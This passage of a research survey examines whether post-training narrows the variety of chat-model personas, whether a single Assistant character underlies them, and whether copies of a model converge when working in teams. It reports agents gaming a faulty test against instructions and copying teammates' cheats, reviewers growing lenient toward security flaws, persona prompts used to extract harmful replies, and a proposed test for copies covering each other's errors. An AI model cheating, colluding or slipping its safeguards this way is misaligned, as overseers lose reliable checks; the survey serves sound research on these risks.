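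Paglieri and colleagues then compared the answers of 100 personas from each of several methods with those of 1,000 real people on a personality questionnaire. Personas consisting only of a name covered 28.1% of the range of human answers. A large set of personas based on American demographic statistics covered 51.5%, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to produce diverse personas covered 54.1%. The evolved generator covered 62.9%, and 98% of its personas gave answers within the human range. The evolved generator also worked with two other models as the writer and actor.

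Gemma produced both the narrow population and the wide one with the same weights, so it could play many people whom it never played when given only a name. Much of the missing variety in stated personality depended on what the personas contained. But an unvaried population may still look realistic to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In one scene, a distracted driver had crashed into the persona's car and badly damaged it. Personas from the simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative, while some of the evolved personas were openly angry.

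The comparison did not include base models, which might have covered more of the human range with the same personas. It also favours the generator, because the generator is given the traits to vary. In the personality test, these were presumably the five traits that the questionnaire measures. The method does nothing to make personas differ on unlisted traits.

Real people's past judgements may be a better source for personas. Sorensen used a language model to turn individuals' earlier ratings into short descriptions of the values behind them. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings that helped to predict the person's other ratings. Grouping people by these descriptions also predicted ratings far better than using the same number of demographic groups. An organisation could write personas this way from the records of auditors who had caught different kinds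 of error, and the differences between the copies would then come from the auditors.

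## Does the narrowing show one character behind every persona?

Chat models' repetitive answers, and the leanings that all their personas share, have several possible explanations. One is that post-training has given the model a single character who plays every part, in which case personas written from the records of real auditors would be of little use. On the simulator view, the model has no character of its own, and each prompt produces a different one. On the plain-entropy view, training just makes likely answers more likely, which could explain the data without any characters.

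The explanations differ most in what they predict about matters the persona prompts leave out. If one character were behind every persona, it would judge these matters the same way each time, so a drafter and a reviewer might both accept the same bad excuse for a late project. If each prompt produced its own character, the two would share the model's knowledge and blind spots but not a temperament. If post-training only lowered entropy, each would give its own most likely answer more often.

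### A simulator with no voice of its own

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters, an idea it credits to janus. As in the mixture picture of base models, a prompt leaves a range of characters who fit the text so far, rather than selecting one.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. They conclude that the base model has no authentic voice and no goals, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down".

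They say their focus is the base model, so they could be right about base models even if chat models do have a character. Narrowing would also spoil their demonstration. A chat model that gave one object a 99% probability would name it on almost every attempt, as if it had chosen the object at the start.

### An Assistant who plays the other parts

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the simulator idea to chat models. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. An example in which the Assistant inserts security flaws into code, for instance, is evidence that it is malicious. This would explain why models trained on insecure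 code also start expressing a wish to harm people.

According to the persona selection model, training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and the prompt narrows it further. Marks and colleagues don't claim that one fixed Assistant is behind every persona. Under their model, the Assistant need not be coherent across contexts, nor must the network stay in character.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains. One extreme possibility is that an alien agent with its own goals wears the Assistant as a mask. The other is that the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. Both possibilities concern what lies behind the Assistant, but the argument about copies requires that the Assistant plays both the drafter and the reviewer.

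Grief-Albert and colleagues tentatively suggest that a chat model playing a Democrat may be simulating an Assistant who is simulating a Democrat. Sending every persona through one character would reduce variety, so they offer this as a possible explanation of their survey results, though the survey did not test it.

### Sharper probabilities and no character

Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that post-training lowers the entropy of a model's outputs without any structure at the level of personas. This sharpening makes each persona repetitive and pushes some groups apart, but it could also strengthen a leaning that all personas share, if the base model's personas already had it. If every persona said yes 60% of the time, sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.3 would raise that to 79%.

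Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because the results of Binz and colleagues indicate that post-training also changes which answers are most likely.

| Finding in chat models | Simulator | Single character | Plain entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persona repeats itself | Fits if fewer characters now match the prompt | Fits, as one actor plays the part one way | Fits |
| Groups are too far apart | Fits if the prompt calls up a stereotype | Fits if the actor overplays the part | Fits where groups lean opposite ways |
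| All personas share a leaning | Fits if the base model's personas share it | Fits | Fits if the base model's personas share it |
| A persona's most likely answer changes | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

Only the last row rules anything out. A shared leaning that the base model lacked would be weak evidence for a single character, because a reward that ignores the persona can produce the same leaning even if no single character is playing all the personas.

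### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

The best-known internal evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied the activations, or internal numbers, of three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under each prompt. They kept the replies that a judge model rated as in character and averaged the activations over them to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each role.

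They then looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and bohemians to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The models' default behaviour lay near the evaluator end, about 3% of the way in from the edge of the range the roles covered. The researchers also defined an Assistant Axis, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles, which pointed in nearly the same direction as this main one.

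So the jobs an organisation would give to copies are among the roles closest to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took 50 such roles, including lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions such as "Who are you?" The models typically took on the role but still identified themselves as AI. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. The researchers then pushed its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, a technique called steering, and it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

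This fits the idea of an Assistant playing an economist better than any of the survey data does. But developers may train models specifically to admit to being AI, and a model could admit this in every role while judging a budget quite differently in each.

### How far does a persona prompt move a model?

The paper by Lu and colleagues doesn't show that the loss of diversity lies in an axis that persists under persona prompts, although Kang and colleagues cite it for that claim. Lu and colleagues measured identity and harmful behaviour, not the variety of answers. The axis persists in the sense that researchers can place any persona on it, but a model's position on it changes with the prompt. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, and that deliberate prompting can drive them away from it. The description by Kang and colleagues holds up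 best for roles like lawyer and debugger, in which models kept their AI identity.

Some personas change a model's behaviour drastically. The three models gave harmful replies to 0.5% to 4.5% of a set of dangerous questions when asked directly, and to 65% to 89% when a prompt gave them a persona likely to comply.

The effect of a persona prompt can wear off. In one conversation, Qwen's activations moved away from the Assistant when the researchers told it to be a broker of inside information. They moved back after several requests for ordinary explanations, and Qwen then refused half the time when asked to help with a fake passport. In a larger set of conversations without persona prompts, the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis. Technical questions and well-defined tasks kept models near the Assistant. A drafter and a reviewer might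 therefore both drift towards it over a day of routine work, although Lu and colleagues didn't test long sessions with workplace personas.

The axis can't show whether all the personas share an actor, because the researchers computed it by subtracting the roles' average from the Assistant's, which removes anything the Assistant and every role have in common. Their search for the main directions also began by subtracting the average over all roles. Both calculations would therefore remove an actor who was equally present in every role.

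### The axis in base models

Much of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's replies through its base model and repeated the analysis. The main direction was almost the same in both models, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. This shows that the base model represents the same differences between characters when it processes the chat model's text, but not that it would write those characters in the same way.

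In a second experiment, the researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they continued openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. This supports the proposal by Marks and colleagues that the Assistant is built from helpful human characters the model had learned before post-training. It also means a direction shared by all of a chat model's personas doesn't necessarily come from post-training, so any test for a common actor needs the base model as a control.

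### What personas share inside a chat model

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, come closest to observing a single character behind the personas. They had a small chat model, Gemma 3 4B, answer as itself (the Assistant), answer as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and write stories about characters. They broke its activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept or behaviour. At the three depths they examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

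A few of the features, when amplified, made a persona act like the Assistant, for example by repeatedly offering help. At the two deeper layers, these features were active when Gemma played a persona, such as a dog, though less than when it was the Assistant. They were absent when Gemma wrote a story about a character.

The prompt format could account for some of this overlap. The Assistant and the personas were both replying to a user, while the stories were not replies, so some shared features may come from replying rather than from a shared character. The main experiments also didn't include a base model, which might show the same overlap when writing a dog's replies in a chat transcript.

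Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that personas share a way of representing preferences but not the preferences themselves. They had Gemma 3 27B, as the Assistant, choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted which tasks it preferred. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the same direction still predicted them, with a correlation of 0.24. Steering along this direction controlled the choices of all six personas tested, raising the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%.

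The personas share roughly the same measure of preference, but its values differ from one persona to another. Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the personas' preferences were drawn towards a common point, as they might be if one hidden agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of it. This is evidence against a strong single-character view, in which the drafter and the reviewer secretly want the same things. It doesn't rule out a single actor behind the personas that has mild habits but no agenda.

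The evidence from beliefs is less consistent. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a persona and measured how far this changed the model's internal representation of falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed. The model took on the persona convincingly, but the representation moved only 0.05 towards that of true statements. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned moved the representation of another set of falsehoods by 0.28. The small shift fits an actor who knows the facts while speaking the lines, but it also fits a simulator, because writing a character with false beliefs also requires keeping track of the truth.

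*Persona Perspectives* (2026) found deeper changes from prompts alone. Liberal and conservative personas shifted how a model represented thousands of common words, in directions that matched each ideology. Under these personas, detectors trained without a persona gave politically slanted ratings of how true or moral a controversial statement was. At least for politics, then, a persona changes the model's internal representations as well as its wording.

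The evidence suggests that workplace personas keep some of the Assistant and that characters further from it keep less. None of it shows that what they keep causes the narrowing.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A fair comparison would give a base model and its chat version the same personas in the same plain interview format, then ask yes/no questions that the personas don't settle. With $L_{iq}$ for persona $i$'s log-odds of saying yes to question $q$, researchers could fit

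$$L^{\text{chat}}_{iq} = k\,L^{\text{base}}_{iq} + b_q + e_{iq}$$

Here $k$ is the amount of sharpening, $b_q$ is a shift that all personas share on that question, and $e_{iq}$ is a change peculiar to one persona. If the narrowing is only a loss of entropy, $k$ should be above 1 and there should be almost no other change. The simulator view allows a large $e_{iq}$ but gives no reason to expect a large $b_q$. If there is one character behind every persona, $b_q$ should be large and point towards the answers the Assistant gives without a persona.

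Suppose two base-model personas say yes 60% and 30% of the time, and $k$ is 3. Sharpening alone would turn these rates into 77% and 7%. If the chat model's personas said yes 97% and 43% of the time, both would have moved towards yes by the same extra amount in log-odds, a $b$ of about 2.3. Researchers would have to read the model's probabilities directly, since a persona that says yes 100 times out of 100 could have a true rate of 97% or 99.99%.

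Researchers could make the same comparison with errors. If the chat model's personas all missed mistakes that at least some of the base model's personas caught, post-training would have given them a common blind spot. The researchers would need to account for how hard the mistakes are to catch, because a better model misses fewer easy ones, and the hard ones that remain are more likely to be missed by every persona.

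Researchers could test whether the shared shift has a shared cause by looking inside the models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to get persona directions from a base model by having it continue a description of a character called Alex instead of following an instruction. With directions from both the base model and the chat model, researchers could look for a component that the chat model's personas share and the base model's do not, then suppress it while a persona answers. If this reduced $b$, the component would be a cause of the likeness and not just a by-product of the chat format.

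Counting the directions in which personas differ wouldn't be enough to show that one character is behind them all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured the participation ratio of Qwen3's activations under different persona prompts, which estimates how many directions the activations vary in. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratio in the last layer was 10.5% lower. Compared with fine-tuning on secure code, the difference was about 7 percentage points in the last layer but only half a point on average over all 94 layers, so the result depends heavily on which layers are measured. A lower ratio would also show only that the personas differ in fewer ways, which could happen without a single character behind them.

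A reward that ignores the persona could still produce a large $b$ and a shared component, so the hardest part is to tell whether one actor plays every persona or training has changed the model's output in general. One way would be to teach a chat model a harmless new preference, such as trains over planes, using only conversations without a persona. Researchers would then ask the same travel question of the default Assistant, a persona set by a system prompt, and a character in a transcript that the model continues. If the persona had the new preference and the character in the transcript did not, the Assistant would probably be playing the persona. If all three had it, the training would have changed the model's output in general, and no actor would be needed to explain the likeness. If only the default Assistant had it, the persona would be a separate character, at least for this preference.

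## Do copies that write alike also act alike when they work together?

Nearly all the evidence on narrowing comes from copies that answered alone. Copies are somewhat alike before any contact because they have the same weights, and narrowing could explain part of that likeness. In an organisation, they also read one another's drafts, reviews and messages, which can make them more alike even without narrowing. If a drafter and a reviewer both approve a flawed budget, they may have shared a blind spot from the start, or the drafter's opinion may have swayed the reviewer. A reviewer built on another model may help in the first case, and hiding the drafter's opinion from the reviewer may help in the second.

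### Likeness before contact

If copies made independent errors, averaging five estimates would cut the typical error by more than half. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found much smaller gains. Averaging estimates from five copies of one model reduced the error by 0.9% to 8.1%, with one exception at 15.4%, and 30 copies did little better. On each question, a model's estimates clustered around its own value, which was usually wrong. Pooling estimates from several model families gave an error 25.8% lower than the average member's, and lower than the best member's. This suggests that a fair amount of the error was specific to each model.

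Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of up to 30 copies of a small Qwen2.5 chat model answer questions separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over two more rounds. They measured agreement before and after this exchange, on a scale where 1 means that every copy gives the same answer. On hard multiple-choice questions, agreement was already 0.97 before the exchange. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78.

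In a control condition, each copy reconsidered only its own earlier answer to the arithmetic problem. Thirty such copies gave the equivalent of about six equally common answers, compared with 1.8 for copies that read one another's answers. Reading other copies' answers therefore reduced variety more than reconsidering alone did, and it did not significantly improve accuracy.

### A model of correlated action

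Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate what copies share because of their model from what they share because of their surroundings. Their example is a market of AI traders. If an asset is worth $120 and sells for $100, part of a trader's order responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards the true value. The rest of the order, $r_i$, responds to other things, such as recent price trends or news. Ross and colleagues split it into three independent parts:

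$$r_i = z_{\text{family}(i)} + z_{\text{environment}} + \xi_i$$

The first part is common to all traders from one model family, the second is common to everyone in the market, and $\xi_i$ belongs to one trader. If the variances of these parts are $\sigma_F^2$, $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$, the correlation between two traders from the same family is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_E^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}$$

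For traders from different families, $\sigma_F^2$ drops out of the numerator. As more traders from one family join, the individual parts cancel out in the average, but a variance of $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_E^2$ remains.

Suppose the three variances are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A large population from one family has a floor of 0.6. Splitting it evenly between two families lowers the floor to 0.4, and using many families lowers it towards 0.2, the part that comes from the environment. This assumes families have nothing in common, which is too optimistic given how similar different companies' models are in open-ended writing.

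The formula also shows why narrowing can look worse than it is. If post-training only makes each copy more repetitive, so that $\sigma_\xi^2$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the correlation between copies rises from 0.60 to 0.86, but the floor stays at 0.6 because the copies share no additional error. The floor rises only if post-training adds to what the family has in common. The formula has no term for personas, so it can't be used to estimate how much assigned roles would help.

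Ross and colleagues estimated the correlations by giving seven chat models 64 trading scenarios. The floor was about half the variance of a single model, and more capable models were more correlated. Having the same developer made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that a common origin doesn't matter. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Each pair also consists of two different models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have much less in common than copies of a single model.

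The market simulations give clearer evidence of the environment's effect. When AI traders received accurate information about the asset's value, adding more of them brought the price closer to it. Ross and colleagues then had every trader read eight comments per round claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. A misleading memo sent to every copy in a firm could have a similar effect, and mixing model families would not remove its influence.

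### Copies in different roles

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of an organisation of copies. In the main experiments, all the workers were copies of one model and differed only in persona and objective. They worked for five rounds, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times.

In the programming task, one copy wrote code and four others reviewed it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. The reviewers scored how ready the code was to use, and the writer revised it in response. In the hiring task, four evaluators with different specialities scored CVs and read one another's scores and reasons. In the peer-review task, a pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist reviewed 1,950 submissions to a machine learning conference, while other copies summarised the discussion and replied on behalf of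 each submission's author.

In most settings, the variance of the reviewers' scores fell by about half or more. The average score also moved towards one end of the scale, by up to half a point, and had almost stopped changing by the last round. Some convergence is reasonable in the programming task, because revisions can fix the flaws that reviewers disagreed about. In the hiring task, the CVs never changed, so improvements to them can't explain the convergence. Reconsidering the CVs might explain some of it, and the study can't rule this out because no evaluators rescored a CV without seeing the others' views.

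Having a writer and reviewers work together reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall. But among programs that the reviewers rated as usable, certain flaws became more common from round to round, such as code that lets an attacker redirect users to another website. The writer kept reintroducing these flaws while the reviewers grew more lenient. Several of these flaws appeared whichever model the team used, so unrelated companies could end up with the same weaknesses in their software.

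In a version of the hiring task, the researchers secretly instructed one evaluator to favour applicants of a particular gender and ethnicity, and to justify its scores in confident professional terms. The other evaluators' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed the instructions two rounds later. In peer review, the gap between the best- and worst-rated research areas widened over the rounds.

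Ganesh and colleagues tried two remedies. Rerunning the same team with different random draws changed individual scores, but the same failures still occurred. Mixing model families, in 16 combinations, didn't prevent them either. However, only the hiring experiments put different models on the same panel. In the mixed programming teams, one model wrote the code and another played all four reviewers. These teams directly tested the use of a reviewer from another company, and certain flaws kept growing more common. They didn't test whether four reviewers from four families would have caught more of those flaws.

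### Mixed teams converge too

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave optimisation problems to teams of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models. The models began with different kinds of solution, but after they read one another's work in full, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, mostly within one round. Reading full solutions tended to help teams of copies and hurt mixed teams, which had more variety to lose. Mixed teams did better if their members worked separately until a final step combined the proposals.

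Since these models have different weights, sharing weights can't be the whole cause of convergence. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise found that, in debates between small models, members of mixed teams gave in to one another about as often as copies did, though it tried only two combinations. Mixing models can still improve results. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a mixed team of eight beat the best single-model team by 14.28 percentage points on logic problems. Mixed teams also kept more varied answers in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, where debating teams from three model families levelled off at the equivalent of 2.9 different arithmetic answers, compared with 1.8 for copies of one model.

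Models still differ when their copies talk among themselves. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that when copies of one model talk to each other at length, their conversations start in similar places but drift towards an endpoint typical of that model. A team of copies may therefore converge on a view that its model favours, which combines both kinds of likeness.

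Copies might also defer to one another because they know they are the same model, but the evidence for this is weak. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a unanimous wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels and 16.4% when labels said they were from the same model family, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels had a larger effect when they marked the participants as outsiders. Models told that they were in a blue group and the others in a green one adopted the wrong answer only 4.2% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

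### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied actions that break a rule. Each agent (a copy that can use tools) received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its program passed the faulty test. Across 17 experiments, Vaid ran about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, and the record usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted that code.

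| What GPT-5.6 Luna agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, nothing on this one | 70% |
| No teammates' work on either problem | 32% |

The last two rows come from teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and whose instructions left it out.

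The agents had the same weights throughout, so a change in their surroundings took them from almost never cheating to almost always cheating. A test of one copy working alone would have missed this. The record may have contributed by showing agents a method that worked, since many copied even rejected cheats. Agents also seem to have treated acceptance as permission, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

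Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Honest dissent helped if it came early. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

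A copy's weights still affect how it responds to its teammates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A team of its copies would probably have resisted as uniformly as the GPT-5.6 Luna team gave in. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may explain part of the gap between the models, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. None of the experiments mixed models within a team, so they can't show whether one resistant model would have kept the others from cheating.

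### Does post-training make copies follow one another?

None of these studies of teams compares chat models with their base models, so they can show that copies of a chat model converge, but not that post-training made them converge more. That comparison would be hard to run because a base model would struggle to review code for five rounds.

Simpler experiments on conformity do include base models. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four pairs of small models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each model answered a question after several participants had all given the same wrong answer. The instruction-tuned version conformed less in every pair, though the difference was small in two. One would expect the opposite if post-training made copies follow one another.

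The base models may have conformed partly because they were continuing a pattern. If five participants in a row have chosen B, the most natural way to continue the text is for the sixth to choose B too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B already has the components that carry someone's stated opinion into the answer. Instruction tuning more than doubled the effect of the strongest of these and barely changed the components that retrieve the model's own answer. Post-training could therefore make a model less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to defer to an opinion.

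Which effect is larger probably depends on how the model is trained. In simulated social situations, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found conformity rates ranging from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B, and no clear relation between conformity and capability.

### From similar text to shared goals

Copies share a goal if they would still pursue the same outcome when the means of reaching it changed. Similar wording, opinions or actions are poor evidence of this. For example, the misinformed traders sold at the same moment because they had read the same comments. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they wanted the price to fall or cared what the others did.

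A group can even agree on a view that its members don't favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions and let them update one at a time after seeing what the others had chosen. The probability that a copy picks the first opinion closely followed

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh[\beta(m + h)]\right)$$

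Here $m$ is the share of copies holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, $h$ is the model's own lean, and $\beta$ is how strongly the model responds to the group. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the training pressure in preference training. If $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, a copy picks the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the group holds the other opinion. A group that starts with 90% against the model's lean settles at about 94% against it.

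De Marzo and colleagues found that the starting split could determine which side copies of Gemma 3 27B settled on for a question about gender. Copies that started evenly split settled on one side, but when 90% started on the other side, nearly all runs ended there. On energy policy, the copies always returned to the side the model favoured. When copies all agree, the reason may therefore be their starting positions more than the model's preference.

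Varied text doesn't rule out shared behaviour either. In the experiment where Vaid checked this, every agent that cheated had written its own code, so a measure of text similarity could have missed that they all broke the same rule. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a task. The copies' vocabulary kept growing, but their topics stayed close to the ones they started with.

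Even the cheating doesn't show that the agents shared a goal. Each may only have been trying to get its own program to pass, and none had to give anything up for a teammate. About as many agents copied the cheater's approach when it sent a message endorsing it (53 of 84) as when it didn't (54).

Copies may still cooperate more easily, whatever their goal. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three models in a game that rewards coordination. All six coordinated less well than the same models did when each played with copies of itself, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, though most did better on the basic tasks. Copies may coordinate better because each can predict what the others will do. That would help an honest team, but it would also help a drafter and a reviewer hide a mistake if both had that goal.

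To test whether copies favor each other, researchers could reward a reviewer for each error it finds and give it equally flawed drafts, some from a copy of itself and some from another model. They would first check that the reviewer can find these errors when no other copy is involved, since copies might simply miss the same errors. If the reviewer then let errors through mainly when it was told that a copy of itself had written the draft, even though this lowered its reward, that would be evidence of a goal beyond its assigned one.
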